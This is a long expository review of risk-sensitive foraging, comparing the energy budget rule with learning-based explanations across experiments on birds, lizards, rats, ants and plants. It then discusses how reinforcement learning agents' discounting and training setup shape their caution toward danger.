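The learner has earned an average of 1.33 from the variable option but will never choose it again. It corrects an overestimate by choosing the option again and seeing more payoffs, but it stops choosing an option it underestimates, so that error remains. With this learning rate, a single payoff of 0 is always enough to make the learner avoid the variable option permanently.

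James March reported in 1996 that simulated learners in simple choice problems tended to become risk-averse for gains, though not for losses. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the underlying bias the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids cooler ones too. They argue that any process that repeats successful actions is biased against both risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also keeps the learner longer with options that really are poor. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners that don't abandon an option they think inferior but choose it less often.

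But sampling can't explain the whole pattern. A learner that estimated waiting times with the same rule would keep avoiding variable delays after an unusually long wait, whereas animals seek them. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* (Buchkremer and Reinhold, 2010) describes simple rules that achieve the best long-term rate of feeding and still favor both constant amounts and variable delays when the averages are equal.

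Houston and Rosenström point out that many experiments also make animals try every option. Caraco's juncos, for example, couldn't abandon a station after one empty visit, because they had to return to it during the learning trials. The effect should be stronger in the wild, where an animal can ignore a food source indefinitely.

### Bees that evolved without scarcity

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) simulated bumblebees to find out what attitude to risk would evolve along with efficient learning. Each bee had 28 genes, which determined how its small neural network was wired and how the network learned from nectar. Each bee made 100 flights over a field of blue and yellow flowers. Bees that collected more nectar had more offspring, but no bee could starve, and offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

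Flowers of one color always held 0.7 microliters of nectar. One in five flowers of the other color held 1 microliter, and the rest were empty. The colors switched roles partway through each bee's life, so a bee had to learn quickly to do well. After 500 generations, efficient learning had evolved in five of ten runs.

The researchers then gave 200 of the evolved bees a choice between flowers that always held 0.5 microliters and flowers that held 1 microliter half the time. The bees clearly preferred the constant flowers. This preference might only have reflected their ancestors' environment, where the constant flowers were also better. To rule this out, Niv and colleagues evolved new populations in a field where all flowers of one color held 0.8 microliters and all those of the other color held 0.3. These bees also preferred constant flowers the first time they encountered variable ones.

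The learning rates that evolved were about 0.8. A bee that expects 0.5 microliters and finds an empty flower lowers its estimate to 0.1, so it switches to the constant color and rarely returns. Niv and colleagues proved that this happens at any learning rate above zero. If p(W) is the probability of choosing the variable flower when the bee's estimate for it is W, the share of its visits that go to variable flowers is

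f = 1/E[1/p(W)].

Consider the earlier choice between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Suppose a learner picks the variable option 90% of the time when it expects 2 from it, 50% when it expects 1 and 10% when it expects nothing, with a smooth (logistic) curve in between. With a learning rate of 1, it returns to the variable option after an average of 1.1 choices if the last visit paid 2, but after an average of 10 if it paid nothing. It therefore makes one visit every 5.6 choices, or 18% of the total. The share rises if it learns more slowly:

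| Learning rate | Choices of the variable option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 47% |

Niv and colleagues' proof requires one option to be constant and makes a mild assumption about the shape of p. It predicts that real bees that learn faster will be more risk-averse.

The sampling effect can also produce stronger preferences than blurred memory can. In an experiment by Leslie Real, bumblebees could choose between flowers that always held 2 microliters and flowers that held 6 microliters a third of the time and were otherwise empty. They made about 85% of their visits to the constant flowers. Under scalar utility theory with bell-curve errors, that share would be at most 69%, whatever the value of γ.

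### Mechanism and function

Houston and Rosenström accept that learning can create risk attitudes, but they reject one popular derivation because it assumes that animals average their perceptions, which may be false. In that derivation, each extra unit of food adds less than the one before to the perceived amount, or to the strength of learning. This makes the curve concave, so by Jensen's inequality a variable amount has a smaller average effect than a fixed amount with the same mean, and the animal supposedly values it less.

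Natural selection does depend on averages, because it depends on how many individuals survive and reproduce. But a memory usually gives more weight to recent events, so their order matters. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an initial estimate of 1, the rewards 0, 0, 2, 2 produce a final estimate of about 1.56, while 2, 2, 0, 0 produce about 0.44. Depending on their order, the same four rewards can therefore lead the learner to prefer either the risky option or a certain reward of 1. The objection doesn't apply to Niv and colleagues, who don't assume such a curve. They use a convexity argument, but they apply it to the long-run share of visits, which is an average.

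Supporters of the budget rule can also reply that a mechanism explains how an animal chooses, while a function explains why natural selection favored animals that choose that way. Lim and colleagues point out that both explanations can be true. For example, the evolved bees' caution was a by-product of fast learning, which evolved because it brought in more nectar in a changing field. Such caution may also do an animal little harm, since Houston and McNamara's calculations suggest that animals are seldom in a state where they should gamble.

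The two accounts sometimes predict different behavior. Perception alone can't explain why Caraco's juncos switched to the gamble in the cold, because the seeds on offer stayed the same. Rosenström and colleagues acknowledge that scalar utility theory does not explain changes in preference that depend on an animal's internal state.

An animal's choice after a loss provides another test. A bird that gambles because it expects a shortfall is even further behind after losing, so under the budget rule it should not switch to the steady option. A learner will often switch after a loss. Houston and Rosenström report that monkeys and people often leave a variable option after a bad outcome, and that rats tend to repeat one after a good outcome. This favors the learning explanation, at least in laboratory tasks where a loss doesn't bring the animal close to starvation.

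Hunger and perception might also affect different parts of the same choice. Shafir (2000), in *Risk-sensitive foraging: The effect of relative variability*, reanalyzed a large set of published experiments and found that the strength of animals' preferences depended heavily on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. An even chance of none or six seeds has a coefficient of 100%, and an even chance of two or four has one of 33%. Shafir proposed that the energy budget determines whether an animal prefers the steady or the variable option, and that perception determines how strongly. The junco experiments fit this fairly well, since birds on a positive budget chose the constant station more often as the coefficient of variation increased.

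Shafir concluded that researchers comparing hungry and well-fed animals must keep the coefficient of variation the same, or they may mistake a difference in perception for an effect of hunger. Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) found that the coefficient also predicts people's choices, particularly when they learn about the options from experience. But the coefficient alone doesn't fully explain risk attitudes, because Bateson's hummingbirds were more averse to variable concentrations than to variable volumes, although she had designed both to have equal coefficients.

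### Artificial learners

The update rule contains a reward, an estimate and a learning rate, but no term for the learner's reserve. If learning alone determines risk attitudes, an artificial agent should, given the same experiences, choose the same way whether it has one unit left or a thousand.

A designer can make a learning agent more or less cautious without giving it anything to lose. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) does this with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The prediction error is transformed before the agent learns from it. One simple version multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ. With κ at 0.2, the estimate for an even chance of 0 or 2 settles around 0.8 instead of 1, where the upward and downward corrections balance. The agent will then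 prefer a certain 0.9 to the gamble, however large its reserve.

The prediction changes if the agent observes its reserve as part of the state. Q-learning then keeps separate estimates for low and high reserves, and an agent that has often run out during training may learn to act differently when its reserve is low. An agent that doesn't observe its reserve, or has never come close to running out, cannot learn this.

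An agent that ignores its reserve can still appear to respond to scarcity. A run of bad luck on the variable option uses up the reserve and also lowers the agent's estimate of that option, so the agent tends to be cautious when it is poor. To separate the effect of the reserve from the effect of learning, an experimenter could give two copies of an agent the same sequence of rewards and then change the reserve of only one.

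## Whether hungry animals take more risks: the experimental record

The energy budget rule predicts that an animal will switch from a steady food source to a variable one when it can no longer expect to meet its needs. If risk preferences come only from learning and perception, hunger should make no difference. Biologists have tested these predictions by giving animals more or less food, or changing how much energy they need, and then offering options with the same average payoff. Most tests have not found this switch.

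### What the reviews found

Early reviews gave the budget rule some support. In *Risky Theories*, Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) reported that animals' response to variable amounts of food depended on their energy budget in some of the 59 studies they reviewed. They concluded that only foraging theory offered an explanation for this, though no single theory could explain all the results. In 2002, Bateson still saw a strong suggestion that animals tend to gamble when they are short of food, but called the support for the rule patchy.

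Many of the 59 studies couldn't test the rule, because the researchers never changed the animals' energy budgets. If a well-fed animal avoids risk, the result fits the budget rule and the perceptual account equally well. Kacelnik and El Mouden's 2013 review covered 35 studies that did change the budget. Only ten found the predicted switch, and failures to find it had become more common over time.

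The rival account, scalar utility theory, did no better. It predicts risk aversion whatever the animals' energy budgets, but Lim and colleagues point out that only eight of the 35 studies found this. Another 17 studies fit neither account.

Shafir found that preferences strengthen with the coefficient of variation, so some animals that seemed indifferent in earlier studies may have faced options that were hard to tell apart. The pattern was clear in nectar feeders. It was not significant in other animals, but researchers had tested those over a narrower range of coefficients and with fewer animals in each condition. If weak preferences do reflect similar options, much of the earlier evidence is more favorable to the rule than it first appeared. A weak preference in the predicted direction then counts as partial support, although a clear preference in the opposite direction still counts against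 the rule.

Houston and Rosenström conclude that the data do not match the rule and that no other simple account fits them either. This is partly because preferences change with the details of the procedure. Gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a single cup might or might not hide a reward, but they were risk-prone when one of several cups hid it, although the odds were the same. Rhesus macaques have often gambled in laboratory tests, yet they avoided risk when they foraged in a large enclosure. Preferences also varied among Siberian jays, with breeders preferring the more variable option and unrelated subordinates the less variable one. Differences this large can give two studies of hunger conflicting results even if hunger has the same effect in both.

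### Starlings

The rule applies to waiting times as well as amounts, because a run of short waits brings in more food before dusk. *Starlings' preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1997) tested this on 12 wild-caught starlings. Each choice committed a bird to six small rewards in a row, with a wait before each. The six waits were equal under the fixed option, while each lasted 3 or 18 seconds under the variable option. For half the birds, the short and long waits alternated, so the total was always 63 seconds. For the others, the order was unpredictable and the total ranged from 33 to 93 seconds.

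The researchers adjusted the fixed wait until a bird chose both options equally often. Foraging theory predicts that birds with alternating waits will be indifferent when the fixed wait is 10.5 seconds, the average of 3 and 18, because their total never varies. But both groups were risk-prone, and the birds with unpredictable waits were more so. The researchers then doubled every reward, which raised the average intake during a session from about 1.0 gram an hour to 1.5, above the 1.38 they estimated a starling needed. Under the budget rule, the birds with unpredictable waits should have become risk-averse, but their preferences did not change significantly.

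The result is weaker evidence against the rule than it first appears. After each session the starlings could eat freely until four in the afternoon, and their weight stayed stable throughout the experiment. When rewards were small, sessions began at six in the morning and lasted six and a half hours on average, which left three and a half hours of free feeding for the birds to make up what they had missed. A forager that compared its needs with the reserve it expected at dusk would have faced no shortfall in either condition.

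Abreu and Kacelnik (1999), in *Energy budgets and risk-sensitive foraging in starlings*, dealt with this problem by controlling how much food each bird had received by the end of the day. On the positive budget, a bird could eat as much as it would with unlimited food. On the negative budget, the researchers rationed each bird's food so its weight fell steadily, but never below 80% of normal. The fixed option always gave five units of food. The variable option gave two units two-thirds of the time and 11 units otherwise, which also averages five.

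The starlings significantly preferred the fixed option on both budgets. Abreu and Kacelnik conclude that aversion to variable amounts is the norm and that shifts with the energy budget are exceptions. Scalar utility theory, in which hunger plays no part, predicts that a starling will choose the fixed option about 65% of the time if γ is 0.4. The variable option had a coefficient of variation of 85%, so low variability can't explain why the hungry birds didn't prefer it. This is stronger evidence against the rule than the earlier experiment because the hungry birds were actually losing weight. Choosing the variable option may not have helped them, though, because if the ration fixed a bird's total for the day, a lucky run would have brought it no extra food by dusk.

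More recently, Andrews, Nettle and colleagues (2018) looked for an influence other than hunger in *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*. They measured telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, which shorten with age and stress. Birds whose telomeres shorten quickly as nestlings probably have less time left to breed, and McNamara and Houston's model of breeding predicts that such birds will gamble more if they are well fed. The researchers offered hand-reared starlings a choice between two pellets for certain and a gamble that gave four pellets a third of the time and one pellet otherwise. Each bird completed at least about 1,000 trials.

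Among the 26 birds with complete telomere data, those whose telomeres had shortened more chose the variable option less often, contrary to the prediction. So did birds that lost more weight during the experiment, although the budget rule predicts that they would choose it more often. Both effects were small. A starling that would otherwise choose both options equally often would pick the variable one about 45% of the time if either its weight loss or its telomere loss was one standard deviation above average.

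Andrews and colleagues did not manipulate the birds' energy budgets, and every bird had unlimited food for part of each day. They suggest that the birds that lost weight may have felt secure enough to carry less fat. If so, the most cautious birds were the least threatened, which would reconcile the result with the rule, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. They had underfed some of the birds as nestlings and made some beg longer for food, and neither treatment predicted how much risk the birds took as adults.

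### A lizard and four rats

Two studies from 2025 found that animals shifted toward risk under leaner conditions, though neither put its animals in danger of starving. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, trained wild-caught lizards from southern India to associate two colors of dish with food. One dish held two mealworms, and the other held either none or four, with equal odds. The 24 lizards in the "satiated" group had two trials every day. The 22 in the "starved" group had two trials every third day and no food in between. Each lizard had 28 trials, some of which ended without a choice.

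Satiated lizards chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Starved lizards chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times. Each group chose the dish the rule predicts about 57% of the time, and both differences were statistically significant.

Banerjee and Thaker did not measure the lizards' energy budgets, but their other data make it unlikely that the lizards were in real danger of starving. Both groups ate about 35 mealworms per lizard during testing, over about 40 days for the starved lizards and 14 for the satiated ones. The starved lizards got about a third as much food per day, yet their body mass changed no more than that of the satiated lizards. Lizards that cope this well with a long shortage have little reason to gamble on a single meal. The starved lizards also waited longer between trials, as Caraco's hungry juncos did, and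 this could have contributed to their preference.

In Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, four rats moved between two enclosures joined by a corridor. In both kinds of enclosure, food deliveries became less frequent the longer the rat stayed. In one kind, each delivery brought a single pellet. In the other, half the deliveries brought nothing and the rest brought two pellets, so the average was the same. After leaving an enclosure, a rat had to wait in the corridor for 5 or 30 seconds before it could enter the next one.

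With the short wait, the rats earned about 70 pellets per half-hour session and spent less time in the riskier enclosures than in the others. With the long wait, they earned about 61 and divided their time evenly. Garcia and Wikenheiser describe this as contrary to the budget rule. But the rule predicts that animals will tolerate more risk when food is scarce, and the rats did. They became indifferent to the risk, though, and did not come to prefer the riskier enclosures.

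The experiment provides little evidence about hunger in either case. The researchers gave the rats extra food every day to keep their weight between 85% and 90% of normal, so a long wait in the corridor did not leave a rat hungrier overnight. A difference in relative variability could explain the shift instead. Rats stayed longer in each enclosure when the wait was long, and the number of pellets varies less relative to its average over a longer visit. If the rats had stayed for the times that maximized their intake, the number of pellets from a risky visit would have had a coefficient of variation of about 44% with the short wait and 36% with the long one. By Shafir's account, animals should care less about risk with the long wait even if they are no hungrier.

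### Ants and pea plants

Some animals avoid risk even when their group is hungry and avoiding risk gets them less food. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021) tested black garden ants one at a time after withholding food from their colonies for four days. Each ant made eight training visits to drops of sugar solution. One scent always marked a medium-strength drop, while another marked drops that alternated between weak and strong. The ant then chose between the two scents in a Y-shaped maze with no food in it.

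In the first experiment, the two feeders had the same average concentration, and 58 of 64 ants chose the safe one. In the second, the risky feeder's average concentration was 45% higher, but 48 of 64 ants chose the safe one. The table gives concentrations in moles of sugar per liter and the estimated probability that an ant would choose the safe feeder in each experiment.

| Safe feeder | Risky feeder | Average of risky feeder | Geometric mean of risky feeder | Chance of choosing safe |
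|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 18% |

The ants' choices followed the geometric mean more closely than the arithmetic mean. They were indifferent when the safe feeder matched the geometric mean of the risky one, as a perceptual account predicts. The fourth experiment fits this account less well, because the ants should have preferred the risky feeder but their choices did not differ significantly from chance. De Agrò and colleagues note that ants may not value concentrations above 1.5 more than 1.5 itself, which would make the two feeders nearly equal to them.

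None of this tests the budget rule directly, because there were no well-fed colonies for comparison. An ant also has less reason than a bird to follow the rule, because workers pool what they collect, so one worker's bad luck makes little difference to whether the colony eats. In earlier work that De Agrò and colleagues describe, whole colonies of the same species showed no overall preference between a steady feeder and a variable one.

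Houston and Rosenström discuss a 2016 experiment by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh in which pea plants, which have no brain, made the predicted switch. The researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and the other with a variable supply that had the same average. The plants grew more root in the variable pot when the average was low and more in the constant pot when it was high. The researchers had predicted this after growing other plants at various constant nutrient levels and finding that the value of extra nutrients followed an S-shaped curve.

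Houston and Rosenström accept that the plants responded to variability but not that the budget rule explains why. The rule assumes that only the total amount of food matters. A plant that gets rich soil early and poor soil later will probably end up a different size from one that gets them in the reverse order, because early growth affects how much it can absorb afterward. A curve based on constant supplies therefore can't show what a plant should do when the supply varies. An organism can shift in the direction the rule predicts for other reasons.

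### Other responses to hunger

The evidence that hunger makes animals accept danger is more consistent. Moran and colleagues systematically searched for experiments that manipulated animals' nutrition and measured their behavior in dangerous situations. The data covered more than 100 species, according to *Poor diets spur risky choices* (2020), an announcement from DTU Aqua, the Danish research institute where Moran worked. On average, animals with a poorer diet made more dangerous choices. This supports asset protection over state-dependent safety as the general tendency. It doesn't support the budget rule, which concerns variability rather than danger.

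Animals can also prepare for shortages by putting on fat. In *Ability to predict irregular periods of food deprivation improves body-weight regulation*, starlings went without food for five hours on 16 irregular occasions over 32 days. Eight birds saw a cue that reliably predicted each shortage, and another eight saw the same cue at unrelated times. The birds with the reliable cue regulated their weight better and gained less. The researchers had predicted this because birds that can't tell when food will disappear need more fat in reserve. A fatter bird can expect to have more energy left at dusk, so it has less reason to take risks. An experiment that records only which dish an animal chooses could miss this weight gain.

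### Explaining the failures

Biologists have proposed several reasons why so many tests of the rule failed. A reason is more convincing if the theory implied it before the results came in, because an explanation devised to fit one failure can usually be made to fit the next.

The body-size argument does reasonably well by this standard. Stephens's 1981 model described a small bird in winter, and Caraco and his colleagues wrote in 1990 that a day's shortfall is less critical for large species. Lim and colleagues report that when Kacelnik and Bateson later compared the studies, those that didn't support the prediction tended to involve larger species than those that did. But body size can't explain why a lizard that can go weeks on little food shifted in the predicted direction.

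Lim and colleagues' explanation is that many animals were too far from the survival threshold for the choice to matter. This follows from Stephens's model, and Caraco and Lima derived a related result in 1985, but Lim and colleagues used it to explain the failures only after they had accumulated. Checking the explanation requires knowing how far the animals were from the threshold, and few experiments provide a good estimate.

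Lim and colleagues also appeal to a second threshold for breeding and the danger of starving before dusk, both of which the basic model leaves out. Stephens had described a model with that danger in 1982, so it was not invented to explain the failed tests. But together the two additions can account for any preference at any level of hunger. They become testable only if researchers measure an animal's reserves and say in advance which model applies. Bateson and Kacelnik accepted in 1997 that some experiments might have tested the wrong model, but added that choosing the right one would require precise knowledge of the animal's biology and of how laboratory conditions affect it.

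Kacelnik and El Mouden objected in hindsight that animals don't know all the odds. This is a bigger problem for the experiments that found the predicted switch than for those that didn't. Caraco's juncos switched after only 12 learning visits to each station. Ignorance of the odds can't explain what starlings did in two other experiments. In the 1997 experiment, they had at least 15 training sessions of 90 trials each and didn't switch. Those with unpredictable waits pecked most at 3 seconds and again at 18, so they had clearly learned when food might arrive. Andrews and colleagues gave their starlings 400 learning trials before counting choices.

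Publication bias would hide failures, so it can't explain why so many were published, and the rule's true record could be worse than ten successes in 35. Suppose that hunger has no effect and that each study has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant shift in the predicted direction by luck. Ten successes would then require about 400 studies, with some 365 of them unpublished, which seems unlikely. But many experiments used only a few animals, and treating repeated choices by one animal as independent can produce false positives much more often. If the rate were 10%, 100 studies would be enough. Hunger probably does shift some animals' preferences, but the published count isn't a reliable measure of how many.

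### A more decisive experiment

A better test would use a small bird close to its survival threshold and record every choice in order. Suppose the bird has ten choices left before dark, each between three seeds for certain and an even chance of none or six. Always taking the three seeds would give it 30, which is enough to survive if it needs 27 more but three too few if it needs 33.

| Pattern of choices | Survival if it needs 27 | Survival if it needs 33 |
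|---|---|---|
| Steady throughout | 100% | 0% |
| Variable until the first loss, then steady | 100% | 25% |
| Variable throughout | 62% | 38% |
| Variable until one more win than losses, then steady | 79% | 75% |

A bird that needs 33 seeds does best if it keeps gambling after a loss and stops as soon as it is one win ahead. A bird that learns from recent rewards will tend to do the reverse. Both birds might choose the variable option equally often overall, so researchers who report only the average could mistake one for the other. Houston and Rosenström therefore recommend studying sequences of choices.

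To separate the effect of need from that of learning, an experiment should use birds that differ only in how much food they need. Researchers could cool some aviaries, as Caraco and his colleagues did in 1990, while keeping the seeds and the time between trials the same. They could also give every bird the same preset sequence of outcomes from the variable option. If only learning affects the birds' choices, the cold and warm birds should choose similarly.

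The estimated requirement would have to be accurate to within a few seeds. Caraco's estimate of a junco's daily needs had a standard error of about 40 seeds, far more than the six-seed difference between the two birds in the table. Weighing each bird at dusk and dawn and measuring its overnight energy use would make the estimate more precise.

Making the deadline real is harder, because few researchers would let a bird starve to complete an experiment. They could step in before a bird was in danger, but a bird rescued night after night might learn that running short of food at dusk does no harm. Starlings and rats fed daily in a laboratory for months may have learned this already. Wild-caught birds in their first few days of testing would be less likely to have learned it.

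## Whether reinforcement learning agents learn to protect themselves

Researchers can let a simulated agent starve as often as an experiment requires, so they can give it a real deadline, which they can't do with a starling. Jarne Ornia and colleagues worked out what an agent with a budget should do if it knows the odds and plans perfectly. A trained agent must learn this by trial and error, and what it learns depends on how much it loses by dying.

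### The price of survival

Most reinforcement learning agents value a reward less the later it arrives. A reward due in k steps counts for γᵏ times its size, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If an agent earns r at every step, staying alive is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

If an agent receives reward r at every step until termination, the discounted value of surviving indefinitely is r/(1 − γ). With r = 1, this value is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An action that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of termination therefore lowers the agent's expected return by 0.5 when γ is 0.9 and by 5 when γ is 0.99. If the action also brings a bonus of 1, the first agent should take it and the second should not, even though the danger is the same. The choice of γ therefore affects how much danger the agent will accept, even when a designer makes that choice for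 another reason, such as stable learning.

A discount factor γ of 0.99 has the same effect on the value of future rewards as a 1% chance that the run ends at each step. Danger that the agent can't avoid lowers the value of survival further. If an agent earns a reward of r per step and such danger gives it a 5% chance of dying at each step, staying alive is worth r/(1 − 0.95γ). When γ is 0.99, that is about 17r, compared with 100r without the danger.

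Training usually takes place in episodes, and the length of an episode also affects how much an agent loses by dying. With N steps left, staying alive is worth r(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), so an agent near the end loses little by dying. It can adjust its behavior accordingly only if it can tell how much time is left. Otherwise it learns to respond to a given danger the same way throughout the episode.

When an environment resets after an agent dies, how much the agent loses by dying depends on whether the learning algorithm counts rewards that come after the reset. Gym, a widely used software interface for training environments, has a "terminated" signal that marks a true terminal state. An algorithm that uses this signal normally sets the value of everything afterward to zero, so an agent that dies loses all the reward it could still have earned. If the algorithm keeps counting rewards across the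 reset, the agent loses only what it gives up by returning to the start, which is nothing if it restarts at once and earns the same reward everywhere.

The table shows how much an extra 5-point chance of death costs an agent that earns 1 per step.

| Training setting | Cost at γ = 0.9 | Cost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Death is final, no time limit | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Death is final, 10 steps left | 0.33 | 0.48 |
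| Death is final, 5% unavoidable danger at every step | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Agent restarts at once and later rewards count | 0 | 0 |

Designers sometimes give an agent a negative reward for each step to make it hurry, which can make termination beneficial to the agent. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100, so raising the chance of termination by 5 percentage points adds 5 to the agent's expected return. The agent will then seek out danger unless the reward for finishing the task is large enough to outweigh the penalties accumulated along the way.

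A designer can also penalize death directly. In *Aquarium* (2024), a simulation of predators and prey, the prey receive a reward for each step they survive and a penalty when a collision kills them. Prey that die also lose the rewards they would have received for surviving longer.

### Mice and agents in the same arena

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared the caution of trained agents with that of mice. Eight mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot searched for them. The robot chased the mice whenever they were in its view and fired a blast of air if it got within about 30 centimeters. The researchers then trained agents in a simulated copy of the arena, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without capture and a penalty of 1 for a blast. They made the reward and penalty equal because the water and the air blast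 are both fairly mild.

The main agent used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and plans a few steps ahead. Each step represented a quarter of a second. Han and colleagues then changed the training to make the agent behave more like a mouse. The table includes the changed agent's results where they report them.

| Measure | Mice | Original agent | Changed agent |
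|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% | not reported |
| Paths that mostly followed a wall | about 70% | 0% | not reported |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% | not reported |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14 | 7 | 14 |

The mice and the original agent succeeded about equally often, but the agent headed almost straight for the goal, while the mice lingered near the entrance and behind obstacles when they couldn't see the robot. The mice also avoided the robot after a single blast, but the agents usually needed several. Two other algorithms produced the same direct, hurried paths when trained for long enough. Han and colleagues conclude that the agents lack an instinct for self-preservation.

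The low overlap mostly repeats the finding that the agent visited little of the arena, since an agent that covers a fifth of it can't have been to most of the places the mice visited. Following a wall also isn't purely a response to danger. *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, by Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, describes the mouse experiment in more detail. With the robot present, the mice took longer and more varied routes and moved at about 68 centimeters per second. After it was removed, they largely went back to two routes along the walls and moved at about 115 centimeters per second. Speed and choice of route are therefore better signs of caution than wall-following.

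A rough calculation suggests that the agent should have been more careful even to maximize its own reward. With the discount factor of 0.995, reaching the goal is worth 0.966 after 7 steps and 0.932 after 14. Doubling the length of a run therefore reduces the reward by only about 0.03, while a capture reduces it by 1. A slower route would be better if it lowered the chance of capture by more than about 3 percentage points, and the mice failed 6 points less often than the agent.

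Either the agent had not found the best policy, or waiting helps less in the simulation than it helps a real mouse. For example, a real mouse can outrun the robot in a sprint, but the simulated mouse moved at a speed scaled to the average. Han and colleagues report how closely the changed agent's paths resembled those of the mice, but not how often the robot caught it, which would help to decide between these explanations.

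### Making the agent more cautious

Han and colleagues first changed the agent's memory. Like many algorithms, TD-MPC2 stores its past experiences and learns from random samples of them. The researchers multiplied the stored penalties by 200, by analogy with the lasting effect of trauma on animals. They also tried filling a fixed share of each sample with bad experiences. A share of one half worked best in short training runs, but in the longer experiments they relied mainly on the larger penalty.

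This amounts to changing the reward. A capture used to offset the reward from one trip to the goal and now offsets the reward from 200, so lowering the chance of capture by one percentage point is worth more than reaching the goal. The agent took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

To produce waiting, the researchers added a penalty on uncertain value estimates. As in Q-learning, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward of action a in state s. Normally it learns from the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state, s′. The changed agent learned from

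r + γ[Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var Q(s′, a)],

where π(s′) is the action its policy would choose, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the variance covers 400 possible actions as estimated by five separate networks. The variance rose sharply when the predator appeared or came close.

This variance is different from the variability of a payoff. Suppose a state offers two actions, one certain to earn 20 and the other certain to earn nothing. The agent can take the 20 without any risk, but the variance of the two values is 100, so with α at 0.1 the penalty is 10 and the agent treats the state as worth only 10. The penalty makes an agent avoid situations in which a wrong action would earn much less than the best one or in which its networks disagree. This caution is sensible around a predator, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent prefer three seeds to an even chance of none or six.

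With both changes, the agent's overlap with the mice rose from 20.9% to 86.1%, and the agent waited about as often as the mice did. It still used the center of the arena more than they did. Han and colleagues call the method a proof of concept because training was unstable and the cautious behavior appeared only with particular settings.

Part of the rise in overlap may also come from pooling the paths of two changed agents, one with α at 0.1 and the other at 0.2. The researchers didn't average their other results because combining runs that each cover little ground can give a false impression of wide exploration.

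The researchers also trained agents on recordings of the mice. Two algorithms learned the basic routes but not the waiting. A third, implicit Q-learning, reproduced both the routes and the waiting. A trained network can therefore represent the mice's waiting, but the original agent's reward and experience didn't lead it to wait.

Han and colleagues let ChatGPT (a version of GPT-4) control a simulated mouse. At every step, the model received a picture of the arena and a description of the task, and replied with a move and a short explanation. The model dodged the predator when the predator was visible, but otherwise entered the arena without waiting, even when its explanation began "Moving cautiously towards the goal". The researchers ran only a few trials because of the cost and report no success rate. They instructed the model to reach the goal and avoid the predator, but did not specify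 a penalty for capture or mention that it could wait. Taking direct paths may have been a reasonable way to follow those instructions.

### Danger without scarcity

Han and colleagues describe the agents as risking "death", but they don't state whether a capture ended a run. Several details suggest that it did not. One of the agent's inputs recorded whether it had just received a blast, which would be of little use if a blast ended the run. In the mouse experiment, licks at the water ports started and ended each trial, so a mouse could flee from the robot after a blast and continue the trial. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), which describes training in a similar arena, calls the original version of TD-MPC2 non-episodic, meaning the algorithm treats no event as the end of a run.

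If a capture didn't end the run, the agent lost only one point and could still earn just as much afterwards. Han and colleagues suggest that agents underrate rare fatal dangers because standard training has no permanent failure. The mice didn't die in the arena either, but their ancestors lived among real predators, and a mouse that treated every pursuer as harmless would have left few offspring.

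The agents had no reserve that could run down, whatever the penalty for capture. Their inputs were the positions of the mouse and the robot, the mouse's heading, the distance to the goal and the record of a blast. None of these represented thirst. The mice were thirsty, because Lai and colleagues had restricted their water until they weighed 75% of their starting weight. But all eight were on the same regime, so there was no better-watered group for comparison. The experiment tests how mice and agents respond to danger, but it can't show whether scarcity would make either of them bolder.

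### Agents with a need to satisfy

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent has an internal state, such as its energy or temperature, and earns reward by keeping that state close to an ideal value, called the set point. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced the approach in 2011. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews it as a theory of how animals learn to meet their needs.

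The agent's distance from its set point is its drive. If hᵢ is the present level of need i and hᵢ* is its set point, the drive is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/n),

where m and n are numbers that the designer chooses. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose an agent needs only energy, its set point is 10, m is 4 and n is 2. The drive is then the square of the shortfall. An agent with 4 units of energy has a drive of 6² = 36. If it eats 2 units, the drive drops to 4² = 16, and the reward is the difference, 20. An agent with 8 units gets a reward of only 4 for the same meal. Food is therefore more rewarding when the agent is hungrier, an effect that the designer of an ordinary agent would have to add separately.

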